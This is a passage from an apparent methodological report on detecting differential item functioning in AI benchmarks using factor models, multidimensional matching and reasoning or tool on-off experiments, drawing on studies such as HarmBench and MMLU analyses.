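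The direction of η is arbitrary too. All 12 added items depend on both traits, so an analyst could add some multiple of θ to η, adjust a₁ to compensate, and get the same fit. Requiring η to be uncorrelated with θ among conventional models, as in a bifactor model, fixes the direction. If general ability and planning are related in the same way among reasoning models, the average of η in that group equals the gap in the formula above.

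The number of items also matters. Two planning items have one covariance between them, which depends on the product of their loadings, so the evaluator can't work out either loading separately. Three items have three covariances, just enough to work out three loadings. The evaluator needs a fourth item to start checking whether one shared trait explains the covariances. The 12 added items have 66 covariances, which is plenty if there are enough AI models to estimate them well.

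### Many labels and gradual differences

Evaluators often have more than two groups, or want to compare models that differ by degree. A MIMIC (multiple indicators, multiple causes) model handles several labels in one regression. The effect of the label G on the trait is impact, and any direct effect of G on an item is DIF. Chen and colleagues describe how setting the anchors' direct effects to zero makes the model identifiable. The evaluator can add a second label for distillation and estimate its effects on θ, η and each item together with those of reasoning training.

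The standard MIMIC model uses the same loadings and the same spread of the traits for all groups. This leaves fewer parameters to estimate, which helps with small samples. *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning* warns that assuming equal spread can bias estimates of non-uniform DIF. The spread of planning skill may well differ between groups.

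Moderated nonlinear factor analysis, which Bauer presented in general form in 2017, drops these restrictions. The trait averages, the spreads, the loadings and the thresholds can all depend on features of the test taker, and those features can be numbers. For an added item and a feature x, the log-odds are

a₁θ + (a₂ + αx)η − d + δx

where δ is the uniform DIF for each unit of x, and α is the change in the loading. An evaluator could use reasoning effort as x, with 0 for no reasoning and 3 for the highest setting. If each extra level raised the average of η by 0.3, an item with a loading of 0.8 should get 0.24 logits easier per level, and any further change would be DIF. Bauer (2016), in *Fitting MNLFA models in Mplus*, shows how to fit the method with two traits, using data on delinquency.

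The analyst still has to choose the shape of each effect. If extra reasoning helps a lot at first and then hardly at all, a straight line will not fit this pattern, and some of the error may show up as DIF. The method is more useful for studying how items change than for deciding which to delete. *Multidimensional constructs and moderated linear and nonlinear factor analysis* (2025) similarly contrasts educational testers, who mostly look for biased items to remove, with psychologists, who may be interested in the differences themselves.

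### Alignment and penalties

Asparouhov and Muthén introduced the alignment method in 2014 for comparisons of many groups, such as countries. Marsh and colleagues (2016) explain in *What to do when scalar invariance fails* that tests of exact invariance usually fail with that many groups. An evaluator comparing three generations of models from each of ten developers would face the same problem.

Alignment first fits the same factor structure to every group without requiring item parameters to be equal across groups. It then chooses each group's trait means and spreads to minimise the total penalty on the remaining differences in item parameters. The penalty for each difference is roughly its square root, so one difference of 1.0 adds 1, while four differences of 0.25 add 2 in total. The method therefore favours solutions with a few large differences and many tiny ones. A later extension by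 Asparouhov and Muthén makes alignment practical for categorical items with more than one or two traits and provides a test of fit.

Alignment can't detect the extra dimension on its own. If the structure contains only θ, the method will report the shifts on the planning items as DIF, even if it estimates θ perfectly. It can help with the mixed model, where it has to set the gap in η. In the four-item example, it would set the gap to 1 and leave a single large shift on item 4.

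A penalty is another way to keep the number of shifts small. The analyst maximises

log-likelihood − λ × (sum of the absolute values of the shifts)

and a larger λ pushes more of the shifts to exactly zero. In the four-item example, a gap of 0 would require shifts that add up to 3.4, while a gap of 1 requires only the 0.9 on item 4.

This formula penalises shifts but not a gap in η, so it favours the extra dimension whenever the two explanations fit equally well. That is reasonable only if the correlations within the groups already support η. *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023) cautions that the accuracy of such penalties depends on assumptions that may not hold. The most important one here is that few items have shifts of their own. The penalty may also set a small but real shift to zero, and it underestimates the size of the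 shifts it keeps. Refitting without the penalty reduces this underestimation but doesn't make the p-values account for the selection.

### A reading test with a trait for each passage

In *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models*, Zhang and Andersson (2026) studied how adding dimensions affects DIF. They used a Norwegian reading test that more than 56,000 fifth-graders took in 2022 and another 56,000 in 2023. Thirty of the items, spread over five passages, appeared in both years. Four of the 30 had significant DIF between the years when the model had one reading trait, and three did after the researchers added a specific trait for each passage.

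Two of those three items belong to the same passage, so the pupils of one year may have known more about its subject. The analysis can't show this because it sets the average of every passage trait to zero in both years, so any lead on a passage has to appear as DIF on its items. An evaluator who fits a bifactor model to AI data and keeps this default will likewise mistake a lead in planning for DIF. On the reading test, though, greater knowledge of the subject should also have shifted the passage's other five items in proportion to their loadings, and none of them had significant DIF.

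Zhang and Andersson then simulated tests with 1,000 people in each group. When the loadings on the passage traits were equal in both groups, even the one-trait model produced false alarms at about the right rate. That agrees with the earlier theory, since the groups had the same distribution of every passage trait. When those loadings differed by about half in either direction, the one-trait model flagged too many clean items. So did a bifactor model that forced the loadings to be equal, especially when the loadings were large. The evaluator should therefore check whether the loadings on η are equal before interpreting the shifts as DIF.

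The researchers also tried 500 people in each group but abandoned that setting because the estimation often failed to converge. Few studies of AI have 500 models in each group, though repeated attempts by each model partly make up for the smaller sample.

### Prediction and overfitting

With 20 AI models in each group, the extra-dimension model has 38 parameters for the added items, almost as many as there are AI models. It can therefore fit chance patterns in the sample. In the analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a structure that fit the data very well predicted new responses badly.

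The evaluator should therefore compare the rival models on responses held out from fitting, and choose those responses to suit the question. Hiding scattered cells of the response matrix tests whether η exists, because if it does, an AI model's results on the other planning items should help predict the hidden one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compared two models of a safety benchmark on five splits of this kind. It fitted each model from 20 different starting points, which is sensible because the fitting procedure can stop at a poor solution.

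The evaluator can test whether shifts are proportional to loadings by hiding the reasoning models' results on one whole item. The predicted shift for that item is its loading, estimated from the conventional models, multiplied by the gap, estimated from the other items. In the four-item example, items 1 and 2 give a gap of 1, so the predicted shift for item 3 is 1.2 logits, which is correct. The item-shift model can't predict an item's shift without the hidden results, so a fair baseline is the average shift on items 1 and 2, which is 0.6. If the extra dimension doesn't predict better than such an average over all 12 items, the evaluator has little reason to believe in proportionality.

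Estimating fewer parameters also helps. The evaluator can estimate the old items' parameters from a larger pool of AI models and then hold them fixed. The evaluator can also use the demand ratings in place of separate loadings on η, setting each item's a₂ to its planning rating times one constant. This leaves one constant to estimate instead of 12 loadings, but it relies on the raters' judgments being accurate.

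### Invariance between language models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue against assuming invariance between language models. Their position paper, which first appeared in 2025, is mostly about tests designed for people. Psychologists have calibrated these tests on human populations, and the tests may measure something else, or nothing, in an AI model.

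To illustrate differences between AI models, Sühr and colleagues use MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal texts can raise its average score considerably, but it would be absurd to say that the model's general intelligence has risen. They conclude that we can't assume MMLU measures the same thing in models fine-tuned on different data, though they accept that its scores are still useful for ranking models.

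The conclusion is reasonable, but the example doesn't show that item parameters differ between AI models. Legal training might raise a second trait, knowledge of law, on which 1,763 of the questions depend. If the factor model included that trait, every question could have the same parameters for every AI model. The example supports the extra-dimension explanation at least as well as it supports DIF, and only item-level data could show which is right.

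The paper's worked example compares GPT-4 with people. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive, and the answers should depend on open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was .60, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. For GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait explained about 6%.

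This is weak evidence about differences between AI models. The 100 test takers were runs of one model, so their answers varied mainly because of random sampling. Each run also kept its earlier answers in context, which can make items correlate for reasons unrelated to personality. The researchers had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They acknowledge that treating one language model as a population is disputable.

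An earlier paper from the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), stopped at the first step of the invariance sequence. No model of human personality fitted the language models' answers acceptably, so there was no structure to compare between groups. The paper left comparisons between model families such as Llama and GPT to future work.

No published study appears to fit a multi-group factor model to reasoning and conventional models. The closest is *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which put both kinds of model on one Rasch scale for problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Leaving out any single model hardly changed the order of the items' difficulties, with rank correlations of at least .99. Letting the items have different loadings changed the order only a little more, with correlations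 between .94 and .99.

That stability doesn't show that the items work alike in both groups. Suppose ten reasoning models and ten conventional ones set the scale, and an item is one logit easier for all the reasoning models. Its pooled difficulty will be about 0.50 logits below its difficulty for conventional models. Leaving out one reasoning model changes that difference only to about 0.47, so the check will pass even though the item has large DIF. Fitting the scale to each group separately and comparing the items' relative difficulties would reveal the shift.

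## Checking whether the flags disappear when models are matched on several traits

An evaluator with too few AI models for a multi-group factor model can try a simpler check. The evaluator tests the items for DIF by matching models on one overall score, works out which traits the items measure, matches the models again on a score for each trait, and counts the flags that remain. If reasoning models do better on the 12 added items only because they plan better, those items should lose their flags when the evaluator compares models with equal planning scores.

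Logistic regression suits this check because the formula can include several scores:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃G

S₁ is the score for general ability, S₂ is the score for planning, and G is 1 for reasoning models. The coefficient β₃ is the DIF that remains when models are matched on both scores.

The planning item discussed earlier had DIF of 0.72 when the evaluator matched models on general ability alone. Also matching them on a planning score free of measurement error brings the DIF to zero. But if noise makes up 40% of the variation in planning scores among models of the same group and general ability, 40% of the DIF remains, or 0.29. A noisy score can therefore leave a flag on an item that works the same way in both groups.

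### Tests with known DIF

Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, tried this check on simulated data, where it is known which flags are false. Their simulated test measured two weakly related abilities. Twenty items without DIF served as anchors, and they tested a twenty-first for DIF. When that item measured one ability and the groups differed in ability, matching on the total score produced far more false flags than the nominal 5%. Matching on both subscores kept the false-flag rate near 5%.

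Matching on the total score could also hide real DIF. When one group was stronger in the first ability and weaker in the second, the chance of detecting a 0.5 shift in difficulty fell almost to the false-alarm rate. Matching on an additional trait can therefore reveal real DIF as well as remove false flags.

Even with both subscores, Chen and Jin detected that shift only about half the time with 250 people per group and about 80% of the time with 500. Few comparisons of AI models have groups that large.

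An evaluator usually has no guaranteed anchors and has to build the subscores from the same items being tested. Mazor (1993), in *An investigation of the effects of conditioning on two ability estimates*, simulated this situation with 66 items and 1,000 people per group. The focal group was one standard deviation weaker in the second ability, and only two items had real DIF. In one condition, replacing the total score with two subscores cut false flags from about 50% of the other items to 2%. But using subscores also meant missing more real DIF, with the miss rate rising from zero to 8–10% on the most complex of Mazor's three test designs.

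Matching on subscores sometimes increased the number of false flags. In one variant, the reference group led in both abilities, and the second subscore came from only eight items with low discrimination. The average number of falsely flagged items rose from 2.7 to 13.7. The second subscore was probably too noisy to account for the lead in the second ability, while the total score happened to capture the lead in both.

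Mazor then analysed two real American achievement tests. On the chemistry test, matching on three subscores reduced the number of flagged items from 16 to 8. On the history test, 16 items were flagged, and all of them were still flagged after matching on two subscores. Mazor considered the lower chemistry count more accurate, which is plausible given the simulations. But nobody knows which real items had DIF, and the subscores came from the items under test, so matching on them could have hidden some DIF.

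### HarmBench with one score and with several

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart and colleagues applied the check to a test of disposition, HarmBench, to find out whether it measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Their data covered 81 models and 398 items from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Two language models had graded each reply, and the researchers counted a reply as safe only if both gave it full marks.

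The items are 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them with different item response models. The table gives the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that each fitted model gave to the actual response. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

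| Structure | Held-out loss | Typical probability given to the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter model | .470 | 63% |
| One trait, Rasch model | .330 | 72% |
| One trait, two-parameter model plus a minimum success rate | .322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, with no item labels | .282–.287 | 75% |
| Three traits, one per request type | .258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one per area of harm | .255 | 77% |

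The first row makes one trait look worse than it is. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a well-fitted two-parameter model should match the data used for fitting at least as closely. This one matched much less closely, so the fitting software must have found a poor solution. Comparing .322 with .258 is fairer, and Stewart and colleagues also treat that as the main comparison. Three traits still predicted better in all five splits of the data.

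The copyright items contribute much of this improvement. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated .785 with each other, but the copyright trait correlated only .451 with the direct trait and .603 with the contextual one. These weaker correlations make sense, because a model can reproduce a song's lyrics only if it has memorised them, however willing it is to help. Without the copyright items, two traits still predicted slightly better than one, with a loss of .278 compared with .293. All these figures pool models from different developers, so some of the structure may come from differences between companies.

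The researchers then looked for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel test with three ability bands and also logistic regression. In the table, the strict cutoff limits the chance of any false flag in a set of items to 5%, while the item-level cutoff allows a 5% chance of a false flag for each item.

| Matching score | Mantel-Haenszel, strict | Logistic regression, strict | Mantel-Haenszel, item level |
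|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| A separate score for each of three request types | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| A separate score for each of seven areas of harm | 2 | 5 | not reported |

Almost all the flags disappear under the strict cutoff, but just over half remain under the item-level cutoff, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Most of the excess is on direct and contextual requests, which have 43 flags when about 15 would be expected. The copyright items have seven, close to the expected five.

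Changing the scores in the same way made little difference to a comparison between 48 closed models and 33 open ones. The number of item-level flags fell only from 41 to 37, and no item passed the strict cutoff with either kind of score.

Stewart and colleagues do not conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic models respond alike at equal refusal ability, mainly because the scores for each request type come from the same items they tested, so matching on them can hide real differences between developers. They also warn that the groups are small. Models from one developer also share training methods, which may have inflated the number of flags under the single score.

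### How a score can hide DIF

A matching score over-adjusts when it removes DIF along with the difference in ability. Suppose the graders misread one developer's standard reply to copyright requests, which makes all 100 copyright items one logit harder for that developer's models. If all 398 items have the same loading, those models' overall scores fall by the equivalent of 100/398 ≈ 0.25 logits per item. When models are matched on overall score, the copyright items look only 0.75 logits harder for that developer's models, and the other items look 0.25 logits easier.

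Now the evaluator gives the copyright items their own score. This score absorbs the entire one-logit shift, just as a total score absorbs a shift common to a whole test. All the flags disappear, even though all 100 items have DIF.

The flags would disappear in the same way if the graders were right and the developer's models did reproduce copyrighted text more often. So we can't tell from the drop from 13 flags to one whether the request types measure separate traits on which the developers differ, or whether a scoring problem affects one type of request.

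### Up to 128 dimensions on five benchmarks

Zheng and Yang used many more dimensions in their September 2026 study, and differences between model families remained. Their dimensions were the combinations of responses that best reconstructed the response matrix, found without using family labels. They did not name the dimensions or assign items to them. They chose the number of dimensions by predicting the answers of models whose owners they had left out. This gave between eight and 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark and the half of the data.

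They then estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each family than these dimensions predicted. To check that the results were more than noise, they did this separately in two halves of the data with no model owners in common. The effects correlated at .31 to .59 between the halves. Of the items with the largest family differences in one half, 32–39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

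To find out whether these differences affected rankings, they built low-DIF subtests:

1. In one half of the owners, they grouped the items by subject or task and by how easy they were.
2. In each group of items, they kept the half with the smallest differences between families.
3. They weighted these items so that each group counted as much as it did in the full benchmark.
4. They scored the models in the other half of the owners on this subtest, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

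A shorter test will reorder some close pairs by chance. As a control, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subtests with the same number of items from each group and the same weights. They then looked at near-tied pairs, in which the two models came from different families and owners and had full scores within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Dimensions in the two halves | Correlation of family effects between halves | Near ties reversed by low-DIF subtest | Near ties reversed by typical random subtest |
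|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64 and 32 | .41 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 128 and 128 | .59 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 128 and 128 | .50 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 16 and 64 | .31 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 8 and 8 | .47 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs of models from different families reversed order. But on four benchmarks, 30.9–47.1% of the near-tied pairs reversed on the low-DIF subtests, 17 to 29 percentage points more than on the random subtests. On MMLU-Pro, the order of two near-tied models on the full benchmark predicted their order on the low-DIF items little better than chance.

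WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, showed no such excess. It has only 1,267 items, by far the fewest of the five, so even random subtests reversed about a third of the near ties. Its family effects still replicated between the halves, so consistent DIF doesn't necessarily change a ranking more than ordinary sampling does.

In the other four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often on the low-DIF subtests than on the random ones. Family DIF is a poor explanation for this excess, since both models in each pair belong to the same family. The low-DIF items probably require a different mix of skills. Subtracting the same-family excess leaves about 7 of the 17 excess points specific to pairs from different families on BIG-Bench Hard, and 18 of 29 on MMLU-Pro.

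The size of the excess also depends on how the researchers estimate ability. When they replaced their approximation with a direct item response model, the excess on MMLU fell from 24 points to 9 but remained statistically significant. The excess also remained on the other three benchmarks. No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items across benchmarks.

### The search for a content explanation

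An obvious feature shared by the high-DIF items might reveal a missing dimension. Zheng and Yang paired 250 items that had large family differences in both halves with 250 controls of the same subject and similar easiness. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 labelled every item for ten features, such as quantitative reasoning, negation and spatial or temporal content. Neither model had information about which items had DIF.

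No feature met the researchers' preset criteria. The largest difference was in spatial or temporal content, which GPT-5.5 found 9.6 percentage points less often in the high-DIF items. With GPT-5.4, the difference was only 0.8 points.

This doesn't rule out a missing dimension. The labels were broad, and no human experts checked them. A dimension might also depend on something not visible in the question, such as which textbooks a family's developers used for training. Each item was also compared with a control from the same subject, which excluded subject knowledge as an explanation.

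Another result does suggest that subject knowledge matters. In the three benchmarks with several subjects or tasks, the researchers picked out the subjects that most favoured or disadvantaged each family in one half. In 58 of 60 checks, the direction was the same in the other half. Items from one subject therefore tend to shift together. A missing dimension of subject knowledge would produce this pattern, but so could a prompt format shared by all the items in a task.

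The adjustment for ability may also be incomplete. In five of the ten selections, the largest permitted number of dimensions predicted best, though the researchers chose a smaller number that did almost as well. They also tried to replace low-DIF items with others that depended on nearly the same mix of abilities. On MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, close substitutes existed for less than 0.25% of the scoring weight, so they couldn't change the amount of DIF in these subtests while keeping the mix of abilities constant.

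### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The strict flags on HarmBench nearly disappear with three traits, while the family effects in Zheng and Yang's study survive up to 128 dimensions. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers measured DIF. The HarmBench comparison used 21 and 11 unrelated models with one response per item. At that sample size, an item of medium difficulty would need a shift of more than three logits to pass the strict cutoff reliably, which is enough to raise a 20% pass rate above 80%. Zheng and Yang had hundreds of models and looked for agreement across thousands of items, which can reveal much smaller effects.

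The 50 item-level flags on HarmBench are a closer comparison, and they suggest that some developer differences remain there too. The studies also differ in what they test and how they define the groups, so their results don't show that DIF is rarer in tests of disposition than in tests of capability.

Adding traits can reduce power further, even when the number of models stays the same. If reasoning models plan much better than conventional ones, few models in one group will have the same planning score as models in the other. Suppose the general ability score explains 20% of the variation in group membership, and adding the planning score raises this to 70%. The standard error of β₃ rises by a factor of about √(0.8/0.3) = 1.6. An item whose DIF was three standard errors from zero will now be 1.8 from zero, even if the estimated DIF hasn't changed. The evaluator should compare the estimates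 and their confidence intervals before and after adding a trait, as well as counting flags.

### Controls that separate the explanations

The most useful control for over-adjustment is to measure each trait with items outside the set under test. As with the ten-item test earlier, the evaluator could write a second set of planning tasks with a different format and grader, and keep the tasks private. Scores on this second set then serve as S₂ when testing the original 12 items. Matching on these scores should remove the DIF if reasoning models are better at planning, but not if their advantage comes from the format of the original items or from leaked answers.

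The second set needs enough tasks and repeated attempts to give a precise score. Otherwise, noise in the score will leave some DIF even if planning explains all of it.

The evaluator can check for lost power by adding DIF of a known size to copies of the response matrix, for example by changing enough of the reasoning models' failures on an item into successes to make it one logit easier for them. If matching on several traits rarely flags the altered item, the disappearance of the original flags is weak evidence that they were false.

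| Result after matching on several traits | Explanation | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| DIF disappears | The groups differ on a real dimension | It also disappears when separate items measure the trait |
| DIF disappears | Over-adjustment | It returns when separate items measure the trait |
| Flags disappear | Lost power | The check also misses DIF that the evaluator added |
| DIF remains | Noisy trait scores | It shrinks when the trait scores become more precise |
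| DIF remains | A dimension is still missing | The items still correlate within a group at equal trait scores |
| DIF remains | The items work differently | It stays the same with more precise scores, and the items don't correlate |

The last two rows need the within-group correlations described earlier, because separate items for planning can't reveal a third trait that nobody has thought of. Even these correlations will miss a trait that varies little within the groups.

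## Switching reasoning or tools on and off in the same model

When a DIF test compares reasoning models with conventional ones, the groups also differ in age, developer and training data, and any of these could cause a shift. Many current models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, which gives evaluators a way around this problem. They can give or withhold tools just as easily. The evaluator then runs the same weights on the same items in both conditions, choosing the condition for each run. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, because they can take away a student's calculator but not the ability to work in steps.

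The experiment needs several models, each of which answers the old and added items many times with reasoning on and off. To study tools as well, the evaluator tests all four combinations of reasoning and tools, since a model may use search results well only when it can reason about them. Prompts, answer formats and sampling settings should stay the same throughout. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with and without reasoning, but Anthropic's interface did not accept a temperature of zero with reasoning on. For such a model, the evaluator can use the same higher temperature in both conditions.

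The comparison no longer depends on which models are in which group, but it still depends on the anchors. If turning reasoning on makes a model follow the old battery's answer format more reliably, the added items will look harder by comparison.

### Calculating the extra gain

Suppose turning reasoning on raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80% on an added item, but only to 60% on old items that it also solves 40% of the time without reasoning.

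| Items | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added item | 40% | 80% | 1.79 |
| Old items of equal difficulty | 40% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Extra gain on the added item | | | 0.98 |

The gains are in logits because percentage points would understate them on items that the model already solves most of the time.

The old items should match the added item in loading as well as difficulty, because gains depend on loading. If reasoning raises θ by 0.81, an item with a = 1 gains 0.81 logits and an item with a = 2 gains 1.62, even without DIF or an extra dimension. The evaluator should also choose the matching items using one set of runs and calculate the gains from another. If the same runs are used for both, an item whose score happened to be low with reasoning off will look harder than it is, and its return to normal will look like a gain.

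Testing one model gives only a rough estimate of the added item's gain, with a standard error of 0.72 logits for 20 runs in each condition and 0.32 for 100. Sorting items into categories after a few runs is even riskier. *R²* (2026) labels a question "tool-beneficial" if a model gets at least four of five runs right with tools and at most two of five without, and uses a tool in at least three runs. A question with a 60% success rate in both conditions would meet the accuracy rule by chance about 11% of the time, and tools would appear to hurt performance by the same margin just as often.

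Medical researchers have a statistical model that estimates the extra gains on all items together. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, write it in a form equivalent to

log-odds = θ + b + (β + ζ)T

where b is the item's easiness and T is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. β is the average gain and ζ is the item's extra gain, which they point out is the same thing as uniform DIF caused by the treatment. They applied an extension for graded symptoms to 24 trials of antidepressants, with 5,313 patients rated on 17 symptoms. The extra effects had a standard deviation nearly as large as the average effect, mainly because the drugs worked better on six symptoms that psychiatrists already used as a separate subscale. In simulations, ignoring such differences made the standard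 error of the average effect up to 50% too small.

The extra gains in this formula average zero over all items, so an evaluator with many added items should define β from the old items alone.

### Comparing gains across items and models

An extra gain of 0.98 on one item in one model fits either explanation. Reasoning may have raised η, or it may have helped the model with a confusing instruction that appears only in that item. If an extra dimension is the cause, then

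extra gain = a₂ × (rise in η)

and the gains on different items should follow a pattern, as they do for items 1 to 3 in this hypothetical example.

| Item | Loading on η | Model A, η rises by 0.5 | Model B, η rises by 1 | Model C, η rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Items 1 to 3 all gain most in model C, and item 3 gains three times as much as item 1 in every model. Item 4 gains one logit in every model, however much the other items gain, which suggests a cause specific to that item.

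The comparison works only if η rises by different amounts in different models, because if it rose by 1 in all three, separate item shifts would explain the gains equally well. The analysis must also allow for those differences. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tests an item response model that assumes the same treatment effect for everyone. In its simulations, the estimates were accurate when the true effect was 2 for every person, but substantially biased when the effect varied around an average of 2.

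Total scores can't replace the item-level gains because they can't distinguish a treatment that helps some people more from one that helps more on some items. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2024) show this in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*. In a reading trial with second graders, the benefit seemed to depend on the pupils' earlier ability. Using item-level data, they attributed this to a link between how easy an item was and how much the treatment improved results on it.

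Like residual correlations, gains that rise together don't show what the shared trait is. It could be skill at coping with an awkward answer format. The evaluator can check this by asking the same questions in another format, again with reasoning on and off.

The items must also be hard enough that models still miss some with reasoning on. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) asked six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times with it on. On the number of w's in "waspbewwy", GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers to 100 and GPT-5.4-mini from 9 to 81. But 28 of the 30 combinations of model and item reached 100% with reasoning. For those, the data give only a minimum for the gain in logits, so they can't show whether the gains are proportional.

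### When "off" still allows reasoning

Both Claude models in that experiment scored 100% in both conditions. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 spelled out the word in its visible answer every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 87% of the time. The OpenAI models rarely did, and they gained 23 and 63 percentage points when reasoning was turned on. Claude's scores therefore don't mean that the items need no step-by-step work, because the models did that work in their visible answers when hidden reasoning was off.

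*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in three small Qwen3 models. With reasoning switched off, 92–100% of their answers on mathematics and science tests still contained reasoning, as judged by a language model. The evaluator can reduce this by asking for only the final answer, using the same instruction with reasoning on and off, and should check the length of the visible answers.

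The "on" setting may not work as intended either. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reasoned on only 21.8% of prompts at its highest effort setting. The main estimate should still include every run in each condition, because the model may reason more often on harder prompts, which would skew a comparison between only those runs and the low-effort runs. *PRIOR* (2026) does this for tools by comparing accuracy over the same 6,431 questions, including those the model answered without using its tools. This measures the effect of having access to tools, which may be smaller than the effect of using them.

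The same setting can also produce very different amounts of reasoning in different models. In Madur's study of moral judgments, the average ranged from 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Reasoning changed the verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and 9% for Qwen. The amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.5 changed 6% of its verdicts with 84 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash changed 1% with 532.

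### Tools that get in the way

Giving a model a tool also changes its prompt, which now describes the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) measured the effect with 500 questions that needed no tool, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Six models answered 98.2% of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 63.5% when a related but useless tool was available.

The models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of runs. In one case it had correctly named an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 99.6% to 100%.

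This would distort an on-off comparison if the old items need no tool and the added ones do. The old items would get harder with the tool, so subtracting their negative gain would overstate the added items' extra gain. A short instruction that the model may answer directly when a question doesn't need the tool would help. A similar instruction from Paturi and colleagues raised Flash-Lite's accuracy with the tool to 64.4%, still far below its accuracy without the tool.

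A placebo tool can separate the effect of a tool's presence from the effect of the information it provides. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) compares working tools with tools that look the same but return random output, keeping the task, model, prompt and random seed the same. The gain came from the information, and two of the small models did worse with random output than with no tools.

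### On-off results for dispositions

In their main experiment, Halimeh and colleagues apply the extra-gain calculation to choices that have no correct answer. Models shopped for groceries in a simulated store. In some runs the store preselected a target product, and in others it promoted the product with a social cue. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning changed the log-odds of choosing the target by −0.11 in the ordinary store and by −1.72 in the store that preselected it, an extra change of −1.61. The share of target choices in the preselecting store fell from 84% to 48%, close to chance. For GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning strengthened the social cue's effect by 2.46 logits, and target choices rose from 91% to 99%.

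In a battery with both kinds of item, these shifts could cancel out in the total. The effect on preselected products also differed between models, as it would if reasoning raised a trait by different amounts. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which the switch was probably weak, showed almost no change. The experiment tested only two kinds of influence, so it can't distinguish a shared trait from two separate effects.

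Madur found that reasoning brought the five models closer together on 21 disputed moral scenarios. Of the ten pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it. However, Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them without reasoning, so some increase would be likely by chance. Agreement over all 100 scenarios barely changed, so new disagreements must have appeared among the other 79, where all five models had agreed. Other researchers can look for traits in the 2,963 released responses, but three runs per scenario are few for estimating gains on single items.

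An effect that stays the same when reasoning is switched off is also informative. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that four models treated sources with specious numbers about as favourably as sources with plausible methods, whether reasoning was on or off. If reasoning and conventional models differ on an item by the same amount with reasoning switched off, reasoning during the test probably isn't the cause. The cause is more likely to be training, which may have included the item's answer.

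### Comparing different weights

Many studies compare a reasoning model with the conventional model it came from, or a distilled student with the same model before distillation. These pairs are more alike than two random models, but training changes more than reasoning ability. A student may also pick up its teacher's facts, answer style and refusal habits. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking and ordinary versions in seven model families. The thinking versions acknowledged uncertainty in 25–85% of responses and the ordinary ones in 4–28%, which could affect scores on a test that rewards caution.

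Wang and colleagues trained three versions of one base model, using reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and direct answers from another source. The table gives each version's accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems.

| Training answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 53.1% | not tested |
| Both kinds | 77.4% | 86.1% |
| Reasoning only | not tested | 86.7% |

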